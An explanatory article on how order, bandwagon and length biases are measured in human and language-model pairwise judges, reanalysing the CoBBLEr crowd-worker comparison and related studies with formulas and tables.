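# Order, bandwagon and salience effects in human and machine pairwise judgements

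## What is compared, and how a bias becomes a proportion

In a pairwise judgement, a judge sees two items together, such as two translations of a sentence or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. Some versions of the task also allow a tie. Researchers often prefer this to asking for a mark out of ten, because marks vary between judges and can miss a small difference that is plain when the texts are side by side. The drawback is the number of pairs, which for fifteen systems is 105 per question.

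People and language models both make pairwise judgements, and both can be influenced by things other than quality, such as which answer comes first, which one others are said to prefer, or which is longer. Comparing people with models is hard because published figures that share a name often measure different things, and because indecision is easy to mistake for bias.

### Who judges, and what the verdicts are for

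Many human verdicts come from crowd workers, who are paid a small fee per task on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same tests as 16 language models, which makes theirs the central study for comparing people with machines. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, instead collected about 3,000 votes from experts and some 30,000 from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better reply before learning which models they are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used school texts that teachers had compared in pairs, picking the text in each pair that students would find easier.

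A machine judge is a language model that receives the question, the two answers and an instruction to name the better one. Zheng and colleagues turned to machine judges because human votes are slow and expensive. They found that GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of the time, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Koo and colleagues paid human workers $2.50 each for 30 pairs, or about $83 per thousand verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand for five language models of 2026.

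The verdicts can be used to rank items, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Two items of equal strength each win half the time, and with a gap of 2 the stronger item wins 88% of the time. Fitting the strengths to a large number of verdicts produces a leaderboard.

The other use is training, in which developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. If judges favour long answers, training on their verdicts rewards the chatbot for writing long ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) traces how position effects in a judge's scores change the rankings that this training relies on. Best-of-N selection, in which a system writes several answers and keeps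 the one the judge ranks highest, uses the same rankings.

### One pair of answers, three effects

Suppose someone asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and two systems reply.

The short answer: "The tree stops making green pigment, and the yellow that was there all along shows through."

The long answer is "In autumn the tree stops making chlorophyll, the green pigment that leaves use to catch light. As the green fades, yellow pigments called carotenoids, which the leaf has held all summer, become visible."

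An order effect is a change in choice caused by which item comes first or appears on the left. A judge who picks the short answer when it comes first, and the long answer when the order is swapped, has chosen by position rather than wording.

A bandwagon effect is a shift towards the item that others are said to prefer. Koo and colleagues produced it by adding a sentence to the task stating that 85% of people believed one of the two systems to be better, a figure they had invented. If a judge would pick the short answer without that sentence, but picks the long one after reading that 85% of people prefer it, the sentence has changed its choice. This is less clearly a mistake than an order effect, because a real majority would be some evidence of quality and the judge cannot know that this one is invented.

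A salience effect is a shift towards the item that stands out. In principle bold type or a picture could cause it, but Koo and colleagues measured it only as a preference for longer or shorter answers. Unlike order, length can be linked to quality. In the example pair, the long answer also names the pigments, so a judge may pick it on merit. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem for machine judges by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list, having GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything, and placing the rephrased copy in front of the original. The padded answer was longer but no more informative, so a judge could hardly justify preferring it on merit.

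### The swap test

In a swap test, a judge compares the same pair twice, with one thing swapped the second time. To test for an order effect, the experimenter shows the short answer first and the long answer second, and records the judge's choice. The experimenter then reverses the order, keeps everything else the same, and records the choice again. If the judge can't declare a tie, there are four possible outcomes.

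| Choice when the short answer comes first | Choice when the long answer comes first | What the judge picked both times | Probability for a coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | The first position | 1/4 |
| Long | Short | The last position | 1/4 |
| Short | Short | The short answer | 1/4 |
| Long | Long | The long answer | 1/4 |

The upper two rows are flips, meaning the judge picked a different answer the second time. The bias proportion is the share of swap tests in which the choice followed the position, or some other cue, both times. Koo and colleagues keep separate totals for the first and the last position. For their crowd workers, who each saw 15 pairs in two arrangements, they divide the number of biased pairs by 15.

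The last column gives the coin-flip baseline, the proportion that a judge choosing at random would show. Such a judge picks the first position in both rounds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the last position in both rounds with the same probability. In the remaining half of cases, it picks the same answer twice and looks consistent by chance. Koo and colleagues ran a random judge through their procedure and got 0.24 for the first position and 0.25 for the last.

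The chance rate in the bandwagon test is calculated the same way. The claimed majority prefers the short answer in one round and the long answer in the other, so a judge choosing at random sides with the majority both times in 1/4 of pairs. This baseline applies only if the experimenter counts pairs in which both choices follow the majority. If the experimenter counts individual choices instead, the chance rate is 1/2. A bandwagon figure of 0.45 is therefore well above chance for pairs but slightly below chance for individual choices.

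Length has a baseline of 1/2 because the same answer is longer in either order, and a judge choosing at random picks it half the time. Koo and colleagues first discard the pairs in which the judge's choice changes with the order, so that a pair already counted as an order effect is not counted again. This leaves the baseline at 1/2, because a random judge picks the same answer twice in half of all pairs and the longer answer twice in a quarter of them, and 1/4 divided by 1/2 is 1/2. But a fair judge need not score 0.50. If the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge picks it 60 times.

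For order, too, a judge who chooses at random gets a different score (0.25) from one who always recognises the better answer (0). A score below 0.25 therefore does not show that a judge is unbiased, because a judge with a real and entirely one-sided order effect can also score below it.

Allowing ties changes the measured proportions. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, allow ties in part of their experiments, and count a pair as favouring the first position if the judge picks the first answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Under this rule, a judge who chooses at random among the two answers and a tie favours the first position in a third of pairs, favours the last in another third, and is consistent in the remaining third. Proportions from tests with and without ties should therefore go in separate columns.

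The other detail is how the answers are labelled. If the first answer is always called "Assistant A", a preference for that name looks like a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues checked for this by renaming the assistants. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and the second in none when the assistants had their usual names. After the renaming, the figures were about 11% and 29%. Renaming hardly changed GPT-4's results.

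### Four figures that all pass for "the bias"

Two hypothetical judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders. The noisy judge has a firm opinion on 20 pairs and tosses a coin each time on the other 80. On average, it chooses the first position both times on a quarter of those 80 and the last position both times on another quarter, which gives 20 flips towards the first position, 20 towards the last, and 60 consistent pairs. The tilted judge has a firm opinion on 80 pairs and chooses whichever answer comes first on the other 20, where the answers seem equally good. This gives 20 flips towards the first position, none towards the last, and 80 consistent pairs.

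A reported "first-position bias" of 0.20 correctly describes both judges, even though the noisy judge has no preference for any position and the tilted judge decides a fifth of the cases by position alone. Twenty fair coins would all land on a side chosen in advance about once in a million tries.

| Figure | How to get it | Noisy judge | Tilted judge | Pure coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-direction bias proportion | flips towards the first position ÷ pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
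| Total flip rate | all flips ÷ pairs | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Net difference between positions | (flips towards first − flips towards last) ÷ pairs | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Excess over plain repetition | consistency rate − robustness rate | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The total flip rate is the most common of these in work on machine judges, though its name varies. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) calls it the conflict rate, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls it the inconsistency rate, and Shi and colleagues report its complement, position consistency. It measures how reliable a single verdict is. As a measure of bias, it ranks the two judges in the wrong order, because the noisy one flips twice as often. Zheng and colleagues suggest treating every flip as a tie, and according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), researchers have widely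 adopted this rule for generating training data. The rule suits both judges, because a pair whose verdict flips gives no usable preference, whatever the reason for the flip.

The net difference isolates direction. Some authors compute it from single verdicts, which makes it half as large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, take the share of all verdicts that went to the first position and subtract 0.5. The tilted judge chose the first position in 120 of 200 verdicts, so its score on this scale is 0.10. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, also pools the two orders and reports how often the judge chose each option, separately from consistency. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, instead build direction into the Bradley–Terry model. They add a term b to the difference in strength between an item and its rival when the item comes first, and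 subtract b when it comes second. A positive b means that the judge favours the first position, and a negative b the second. The estimated strengths then give a ranking corrected for this bias.

Real judges come close to the invented ones. Brocai and Becker had two small OpenAI models compare the school texts. The models were about equally consistent, with GPT-5.4-nano keeping its verdict after the swap in 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini in 80%. But 61% of nano's flips favoured the first text, compared with 97% of mini's. Per 100 pairs, nano flipped towards the first text about 13 times and towards the second about 9 times, while mini flipped towards the first about 19 times and towards the second about once. The net difference, as a proportion of all pairs, is about 0.05 for nano and 0.19 for mini. A model can also favour the last position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini flipped towards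 the last position 273 times and towards the first 27 times.

A judge that strongly favours one position can still produce a good ranking. Mini, the more one-sided of the two, came closer to the teachers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.69. Its verdicts flipped mostly on pairs that the teachers' verdicts also placed close together. It kept its verdict in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and in 96% of the furthest quarter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two items of nearly equal strength have nearly equal chances of winning, so Brocai and Becker regard flips on such pairs as expected noise. That defence depends on asking in both orders. If a researcher asks only once and always puts one system's answers first, a judge that favours the first position will decide the close calls for that system.

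The net difference can also miss a position bias that changes direction between tasks. Shi and colleagues found that the same machine judge could favour the first position on one kind of task and the last on another. Pooling the tasks cancels these opposite preferences, so such a judge could produce 20 flips each way, like the noisy judge, even though position decided every one of them.

Plain repetition tells the two apart. Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and define the consistency rate, CR, as the share of verdicts that stay the same. Then they change one thing, such as the order of the answers or a sentence about what most people prefer. The share of verdicts that stay the same after this change is the robustness rate, RR. The excess is

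E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR,

the share of verdicts that the cue changes, minus the share that changes when the same question is simply repeated. The noisy judge tosses new coins on 80 pairs at every repetition and changes 40 verdicts, just as many as after a swap, so its excess is 0. The judge whose leans cancel repeats itself perfectly and has an excess of 0.40. The tilted judge also repeats itself, and has an excess of 0.20.

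Subtracting the proportion of verdicts that change under repetition alone can understate a cue's effect but does not overstate it, as long as chance changes verdicts no more often on the altered prompts than on the repeated ones. Suppose that chance changes a verdict with probability r and the cue changes it with probability q, independently of each other. If both change a verdict, it returns to its original value, so the experimenter sees a change only when exactly one of them acts, with probability q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. Subtracting r leaves E = q(1 − 2r). In the example that Lukassen and colleagues give, chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the cue changes 20. Chance reverses 2 of those 20 changes and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 26 verdicts differ, compared with 10 under repetition. The excess is 0.16, below the true effect of 0.20.

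A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone doesn't show that a judge is fair. Norman and colleagues found two machine judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a lean of more than 0.10 on their halved scale. They ran all their judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. At that setting the excess is close to the total flip rate, because verdicts hardly change on repetition and there is little to subtract. A model that is undecided about a pair will then give the same verdict whenever the prompt is repeated, but perhaps a different one when the order changes. The excess includes this change as an effect of order, so the net difference is still needed to show whether there is a lean.

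For bandwagon effects, the excess and the bias proportion come from different comparisons, so a value of 0.20 means something different for each. Koo and colleagues move the claimed majority from one answer to the other and count the pairs in which the judge's choice moved with it. Lukassen and colleagues compare a prompt without the claim to one with it. Their claim always backs the worse answer, so it cannot change the verdict of a judge who already preferred that answer.

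The excess is hard to measure in people because they may recognise a repeated pair and give their old answer from memory, whereas a language model that receives the same prompt in a fresh session has no trace of the earlier one. The crowd workers of Koo and colleagues judged every pair in two arrangements and never saw the same arrangement twice. Their answers can yield a bias proportion, a flip rate and a net difference, but the excess cannot be calculated without repeated judgements of the same arrangement.

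## The 2023 study that gave crowd workers and models the same tests

Koo and colleagues built CoBBLEr (Cognitive Bias Benchmark for LLMs as Evaluators) to measure how often something other than quality determines a model's judgement. They also gave crowd workers a reduced version of the tests, and concluded that people show the same biases, but less than the models do on average. That conclusion is right about order. For the bandwagon effect, how strongly it holds depends on which models are included in the average. The gap between people and models is tiny for length, and irrelevant facts influenced people about as much as they influenced the models.

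Koo and colleagues released the study as a preprint in September 2023 and published it as a paper in August 2024. The published version replaces some of the models and adds several useful control tests. The preprint contains more about people because it reports both directions of their order effect.

### What the models had to do

The material was 50 questions. Half came from ELI5, a collection drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a five-year-old, and half from StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. Each model answered all 50, and each then judged everyone's answers in pairs. With 15 models that makes 5,250 pairs in all, and 10,500 verdicts per test once every pair has had its second version. (The preprint's text counts 15 models, but its results table lists 16.)

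Each prompt contained the question, a reference answer and the two competing answers, labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The model had to name the more coherent answer in one fixed sentence, with no explanation and no option of a tie. Koo and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1.0, so some verdicts would have changed between runs of the same prompt.

Koo and colleagues tested for order effects by swapping the two answers. For the bandwagon test, they put the invented 85% majority in a line after the two answers, in favour of each system once. For the distraction test, they kept this layout but replaced the majority with an irrelevant fact about one of the systems, such as that it liked apples and oranges, could do a 60-second handstand, or had been all around Europe twice. They did not test length separately, but measured its effect from the verdicts in the order test.

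The benchmark also tested whether models favour their own answers and whether they react to the real names of other models. Crowd workers took neither test, since they had no answers in the pool.

### What the crowd workers had to do

For each test, Koo and colleagues recruited 75 workers on Mechanical Turk. All lived in one of five English-speaking countries, had completed more than 10,000 tasks on the platform and had an approval rate above 97%. They first had to pass a qualification round with three example questions.

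The 75 workers formed 25 groups of three, and each group received one question. Each worker compared 15 randomly chosen pairs of answers to that question in both orders, for a total of 30 comparisons. Each test therefore covered 375 different pairs and produced 2,250 verdicts.

So a worker read the same question 30 times, and the answers recurred too. The 15 pairs had 30 slots, filled with answers from only about 15 systems, so a typical answer appeared in two pairs and therefore in four comparisons. By the end, an attentive worker would have known most of the answers and might well have had a favourite.

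In the order experiment, the worker saw the question, the reference answer and two buttons. Double-clicking the first button revealed System A's answer, and double-clicking the second revealed System B's, so "first" meant first in time as well as first on the screen. In the bandwagon experiment, both answers were visible side by side from the start, with a note beneath them.

The question on one sample screen is whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre. The reference answer is no, because Sartre was born in 1905 and Elizabeth died in 1603. System A answers that there is no evidence she read them, while System B gives the dates. The screen shows the line "Note: 85% of people believe that System A is better." under the answers. The note favors A, although a worker who wants the answer closest to the reference has a reason to pick B.

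The instructions urged workers to read everything carefully because each set was "not same with the previous question". That may have been true of consecutive screens, but half of the 30 comparisons were reversals of the other half. Workers took an average of 47 minutes on the order task, 57 on the bandwagon task and 51 on the distraction task. At $2.50 a task, they earned roughly $3 an hour if they worked throughout. Such low pay doesn't encourage workers to weigh the thirtieth comparison as carefully as the first, and careless choices look like flips.

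### What the workers chose

The preprint sets the workers beside Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study.

| Judge | First answer both times | Last answer both times | Longer answer | Followed the majority | Followed the irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crowd workers | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
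| Vicuna 13B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The published version gives only the larger order figure for people, 0.20, which is not enough to tell whether they leaned towards the first answer or were merely undecided. The two figures together show that workers flipped on 38% of pairs, almost equally in both directions, with a net difference of 0.02. In about 225 of 1,125 swap tests, workers chose the first answer both times, and in about 200 they chose the last both times. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a gap of that size would be about one standard deviation.

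Those proportions are close to those of the noisy judge, who tosses a coin on four pairs in five. GPT-4 flipped on only 23% of pairs, far fewer than the workers did, but its flips favoured the first answer nearly three times as often as the last. The net difference was 0.11, a stronger lean than the workers showed. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, flipped on 38% of pairs, the same share as the workers, and leaned towards the last answer by 0.10.

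But an average over 75 people can hide individual biases. If some workers habitually chose the first answer and about as many chose the last, the two groups would cancel out. The same averaging hides biases among the preprint's 16 models. Their mean is 0.29 for the first position and 0.24 for the last, a net difference of 0.05, even though Falcon chose the first answer in 74% of pairs and Baize chose the last in 95%. Koo and colleagues don't report results for individual workers, so some workers may also have favored one position, as Falcon and Baize did.

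How well the workers agreed with each other offers a hint that noise was a large part of it. For each worker, Koo and colleagues ranked the systems by the share of comparisons they had won. They then compared the rankings within each group of three by rank-biased overlap, a measure of similarity that gives most weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · (number of items the two top-d lists share ÷ d), summed over d from 1 to 15, with p = 0.8.

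Average agreement was 0.33 in the order test, 0.44 in the bandwagon test and 0.38 in the distraction test. Koo and colleagues call this "a modest degree of agreement", which overstates it. Two random rankings of 15 items share on average d/15 of their top d items, for which the formula gives about 0.29. With 13 items, which is closer to the number that 15 random pairs would cover, it gives about 0.31. Agreement in the order test was barely higher. Rankings built on so few comparisons exaggerate small disagreements, so the workers may have agreed on single pairs more often than 0.33 suggests. But a group that agreed firmly about which answers were good would have scored much higher.

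The length result is weaker still. People preferred the longer answer 52% of the time. If Koo and colleagues excluded flipped pairs for people, as they did for models, about 700 pairs remain, and 52% is roughly one standard error from an even split. They also don't report how often the longer answer was better, so the 52% could reflect a slight preference for length or a slight failure to choose longer answers when they were better.

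### What counts as following the majority

The figure of 0.47 is harder to interpret than the others because its meaning depends on how Koo and colleagues counted. It is well above chance if it is a share of pairs, but as a share of single choices it would mean that people slightly resisted the note.

Koo and colleagues don't give a formula for this test. They say an unbiased judge should pick the highlighted answer around 25% of the time, which is right for pairs of choices but not for single ones. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that reran the benchmark on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is a little clearer, describing the procedure as evaluating one pair twice with a change. The instructions with Koo and colleagues' code explain how to run the tests but not how to score them.

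GPT-4's results are strong evidence that the bias scores count pairs rather than single choices. It scored 0.00 on the bandwagon test while giving a valid answer 99% of the time. The note backs each answer once, so a judge who ignores it agrees with it in exactly half of all single choices. If the score counted single choices, GPT-4 would have had to oppose the majority every time, even when the majority backed the answer it preferred. Its distraction score is also 0.00, so it would have had to vote against whichever system was said to like apples and oranges. A score of 0.00 by pairs only requires that its verdict never moved with the note. Koo and colleagues also divided each worker's biased cases by 15, the number of pairs, and not by 30, which suggests that the human scores count pairs too.

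If 0.47 is a share of pairs, the effect is large. A rough check on whether it could be chance is to treat the workers as differing as much as possible, with each following the note on every pair or on none. The standard error with 75 workers would then be about 0.06, which puts 0.47 almost four standard errors above 0.25 and the distraction figure, 0.35, about two above it. The check is rough because three workers shared each question, but Koo and colleagues report no test for the human figures. For the models, they did compare each order proportion with random choice. Nearly all of the differences were significant, which was almost inevitable with thousands of pairs per model.

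The chance rate of 0.25 is arguably too high for people, because it assumes a judge with no opinions. Workers in the order test kept their verdict on 62% of pairs. If their verdicts were as unstable here as in the order test and the note had no influence, half of the remaining 38% would change to match the note by chance, which gives a rate of 0.19. Compared with that rate, the majority note added about 0.28. The irrelevant fact, which mentioned a system's taste in fruit, added about 0.16, more than half as much.

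For the human test, Koo and colleagues say they made the second version of each pair by reversing the order of the answers, but they don't say whether the note then named a different position or still named "System A". If it always named System A, a worker who picked the first answer every time would seem to follow the majority perfectly. The 0.47 could then include the 0.20 of pairs that went to the first position in the order test, though more than half of the effect would remain.

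### Are people less biased than the models on average?

The model figures are now a historical record. Koo and colleagues warned that they might soon be out of date, and noted that OpenAI had already withdrawn InstructGPT. The preprint's full results follow, and the last column gives the average share of prompts to which the model gave a usable answer.

| Model (parameters) | First both times | Last both times | Longer answer | Majority | Irrelevant fact | Valid answers |
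|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| ChatGPT (175B) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| InstructGPT (175B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA 2 (70B) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA (65B) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Cohere (54B) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Falcon (40B) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
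| Alpaca (13B) | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| OpenAssistant (12B) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Dolly 2 (12B) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baize (7B) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Koala (7B) | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| WizardLM (7B) | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
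| MPT (7B) | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| RedPajama (3B) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Some of these rows hardly measure bias. Dolly 2 never gave a valid answer, and its zeros count in the averages as perfect scores on order, majority and distraction, and as a total preference for short answers on length. LLaMA answered 3% of the bandwagon prompts. LLaMA 2 gave a valid answer to 17% of the order prompts, yet its first-position score is 0.47. That score cannot be a share of all pairs, because a pair counts as biased only if both answers are valid. It is presumably a share of only the pairs that the model answered.

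How well the study's conclusion holds therefore depends on which models are averaged. The published version replaced Dolly 2 and RedPajama with two newer models, Mistral and OLMo. The table below gives the mean for the published version's 16 models, the preprint's 16, and the eight models that gave valid answers more than 80% of the time. For order effects, the mean uses the direction in which each model was more biased.

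| | Order, worse direction | Longer answer | Majority | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 16 models, published version | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 16 models, preprint | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 8 models with over 80% valid answers | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

For order bias, the claim holds under every version of the average, but the gap between 0.20 for people and 0.50 for models somewhat overstates people's advantage. The model average uses each model's own worse direction, whereas the human figure uses the worse direction for the whole group, in which individual leans may have cancelled out. A fair comparison would average each worker's own worse direction. Koo and colleagues don't report that average, but it can't exceed the total flip rate of 0.38, because a worker's flips in one direction can't outnumber their total flips.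 People therefore beat the average model by at least 0.08 and possibly by 0.30, whichever row is used.

The length results give the claim very little support. The models are 0.02 to 0.06 away from an even split and people are 0.02 away, but we can't tell which were closer to the correct split without knowing which answers were better.

The bandwagon comparison is weak over all 16 models and strong over the eight that reliably answered. In the preprint, seven models score 0.28 or less and nine score 0.72 or more, so the average of 0.50 describes none of them. Most of the low scores belong to models that often failed to answer, and a model that produces no verdict can't follow a majority. GPT-4 is the exception, because it answered nearly every prompt and the note had no effect on its verdicts. People in 2023 were therefore much easier to sway with an invented majority than GPT-4, the best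 machine judge of the day, but much harder to sway than most of the other models.

On irrelevant facts, people did slightly worse than the 16-model average and no better than the eight reliable models. Koo and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the human figure exceeded the averages for three of their four size groups, but they leave this out of their conclusion, which describes people as relatively less biased in general.

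Their group-by-group comparisons also leave out groups elsewhere. For the bandwagon effect, they compare people's 0.47 with the means of three size groups (0.57, 0.76 and 0.57) but omit the models between 40 and 70 billion parameters, whose mean is 0.29. They don't explain this omission, though there may be a good reason for it, since two of the four models in that group often failed to answer. The group missing from the length comparison has a mean of 0.50, below people's 0.52.

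Vicuna is an awkward choice for the only model shown alongside people. When Koo and colleagues asked it to judge accuracy, factuality and helpfulness as well as coherence, its first-position score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, a change as large as the entire human score. The larger Vicuna, with 33 billion parameters, scored 0.95 in the preprint. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, Vicuna did so in 99% of cases, against 1% for GPT-4, so its forced choices may have had little to do with preference. We don't know how many ties the crowd workers would have declared, but probably more than a few, since 38% of their verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

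### When nobody prefers the answer

In the published version, Koo and colleagues added a control that shows identical bandwagon scores can have different causes. They changed the note to say that 0% of people preferred the named system. A judge that understands this note and follows majorities should move away from the named answer. They ran eight models on this control, and the results can be compared with the preprint's distraction scores for the same eight.

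| Model | 85% prefer it | 0% prefer it | Irrelevant fact about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Baize | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ChatGPT and Vicuna have similar scores in the first column. ChatGPT showed a bandwagon effect in the ordinary sense, because its choices depended on what the note claimed, and it never chose an answer that the note said nobody liked. Vicuna chose the named system about four times in five whether the note said that 85% of people preferred it, that nobody did, or, as a distraction, that it liked apples and oranges. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna reacted to the phrase about people believing a system to be better and overlooked the number. But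 the distraction sentences don't contain that phrase and had just as strong an effect, so merely naming a system may have been enough. InstructGPT and Alpaca also failed the control, and WizardLM and Baize were near the chance rate.

Another variation replaced 85% with a random figure between 50% and 85%. Most of the eight models followed the majority about as often as before or somewhat less. But Vicuna's score rose to 0.96, which is hard to explain if the model was at all sensitive to the size of the majority.

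People followed the stated majority in 47% of pairs and chose the system with an irrelevant fact attached in 35%. Part of the 47% may therefore come from a note drawing attention to one answer. Nobody tested people with a note giving 0% support for an answer, which is the control the human result most needs. The distraction result is a reason to run it, even though most readers will assume that people would not choose an answer they were told nobody liked. The two figures come from separate tests, each with its own 75 places for workers, so the 12-point difference between them is only a rough estimate of the majority's own effect.

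### Memory, and the missing repetition

Koo and colleagues chose their tests by three criteria. One, which they call memorylessness, is that no verdict should depend on earlier ones. The models met this criterion, but the workers could not, because they saw both versions of every pair in one sitting, among 28 other comparisons about the same question.

Memory and boredom could have pushed the results in opposite directions. A worker who remembered choosing the answer with the dates would choose it again after the swap, and so look more consistent than a fresh reader. A worker who noticed that the majority had switched sides might have stopped believing the notes, which would lower the bandwagon score. But a worker who was bored by the twentieth screen might have clicked without reading, or followed the note to save time. Workers still flipped on 38% of pairs even with the help of memory,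 so boredom seems to have had at least as strong an effect.

The models and the workers also judged different sets of pairs. The models judged every pair for all 50 questions, while the workers judged a random sample of pairs for 25 of them. Judges flip most on close pairs, so if the sample contained a larger share of close pairs than the full set, people would look less consistent than they are. Koo and colleagues could have removed this problem without collecting new judgements by computing the models' scores on just the 375 pairs that people saw, but they report no such figures.

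Measuring the excess would have needed new data, because neither the workers nor the models judged the same arrangement twice. Repeating the models' prompts would have been easy. Showing the workers each of the 15 pairs a third time, in its original arrangement and preferably on another day, would have cost about $94 per test at the rate Koo and colleagues paid.

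## Order effects in human annotation and choice

The crowd workers in the 2023 study showed no real preference for either position. Other groups have shown clearer preferences, though not always for the same position. Their preference was a few percentage points at most when they worked carefully, but much larger when they chose quickly or when one option was easier to pick.

Most of the experiments below showed each person a pair in one order only, so we can't count flips in their results. We can still calculate the net difference, which equals the first position's share of all verdicts minus the last position's, because a consistent pair gives each position one win. It also equals the amount an item gains by moving from second place to first. We can calculate it from single verdicts too, provided that the better item is equally likely to be in either place.

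### Annotators who favoured the second answer

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise judgements to HelpSteer2, a dataset Nvidia built for training reward models. Paid annotators read a prompt and two responses, and rated each for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose one of six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equal. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements.

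Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%. The other 22% averaged zero because the annotators disagreed. The 5.1-point gap favours the last position and, with roughly 9,000 pairs, is more than five standard errors from zero.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may have shown a recency effect, preferring the response they read last because it made a stronger impression. Alternatively, stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1, in which case the annotators were right to prefer it.

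The helpfulness ratings show almost the same gap, with Response 2 rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. This gap would be expected if the second responses were better. But the annotators gave these ratings in the same sitting, with the responses in the same order, so recency could have raised Response 2's ratings too.

The strength of the preferences is weak evidence of an order effect. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point lead. Stronger preferences were split almost evenly, with about 23% for Response 2 and 22% for Response 1. If stronger models had written Response 2 more often, its lead should have been at least as visible in these pairs. Showing a few hundred of the pairs again in reverse order would have settled whether order was the cause.

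The same problem affects *PerSo* (2026), a persuasion benchmark that reports how often people and models chose option A or B. The second option, B, was correct for most of the items the human annotators saw, so a human preference for B may only mean that the annotators answered correctly.

Wang and colleagues regard 5.1 points as small because Zheng and colleagues had found a position bias of between 25% and 75% in machine judges. This compares a net difference with swap-test results, which Zheng and colleagues reported as flips. The two measures can differ widely. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), machine judges chose whichever response was shown first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever was shown second in 4.2%, a difference of 11 points, but they kept their verdict in only 64.8%.

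The contrast still holds when the machine figures are converted to net differences. Claude-v1's flips all favoured the first answer, so its figure stays at 75 points. GPT-4 flipped towards the first answer in 30% of cases and towards the second in 5%, a net difference of 25 points, which is probably where the range came from. The annotators favoured one position much less than either model did. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the bias "minimally affects" the usefulness of the human preferences, but that conclusion depends on how often a single verdict would change after a swap, which nobody measured for HelpSteer2.

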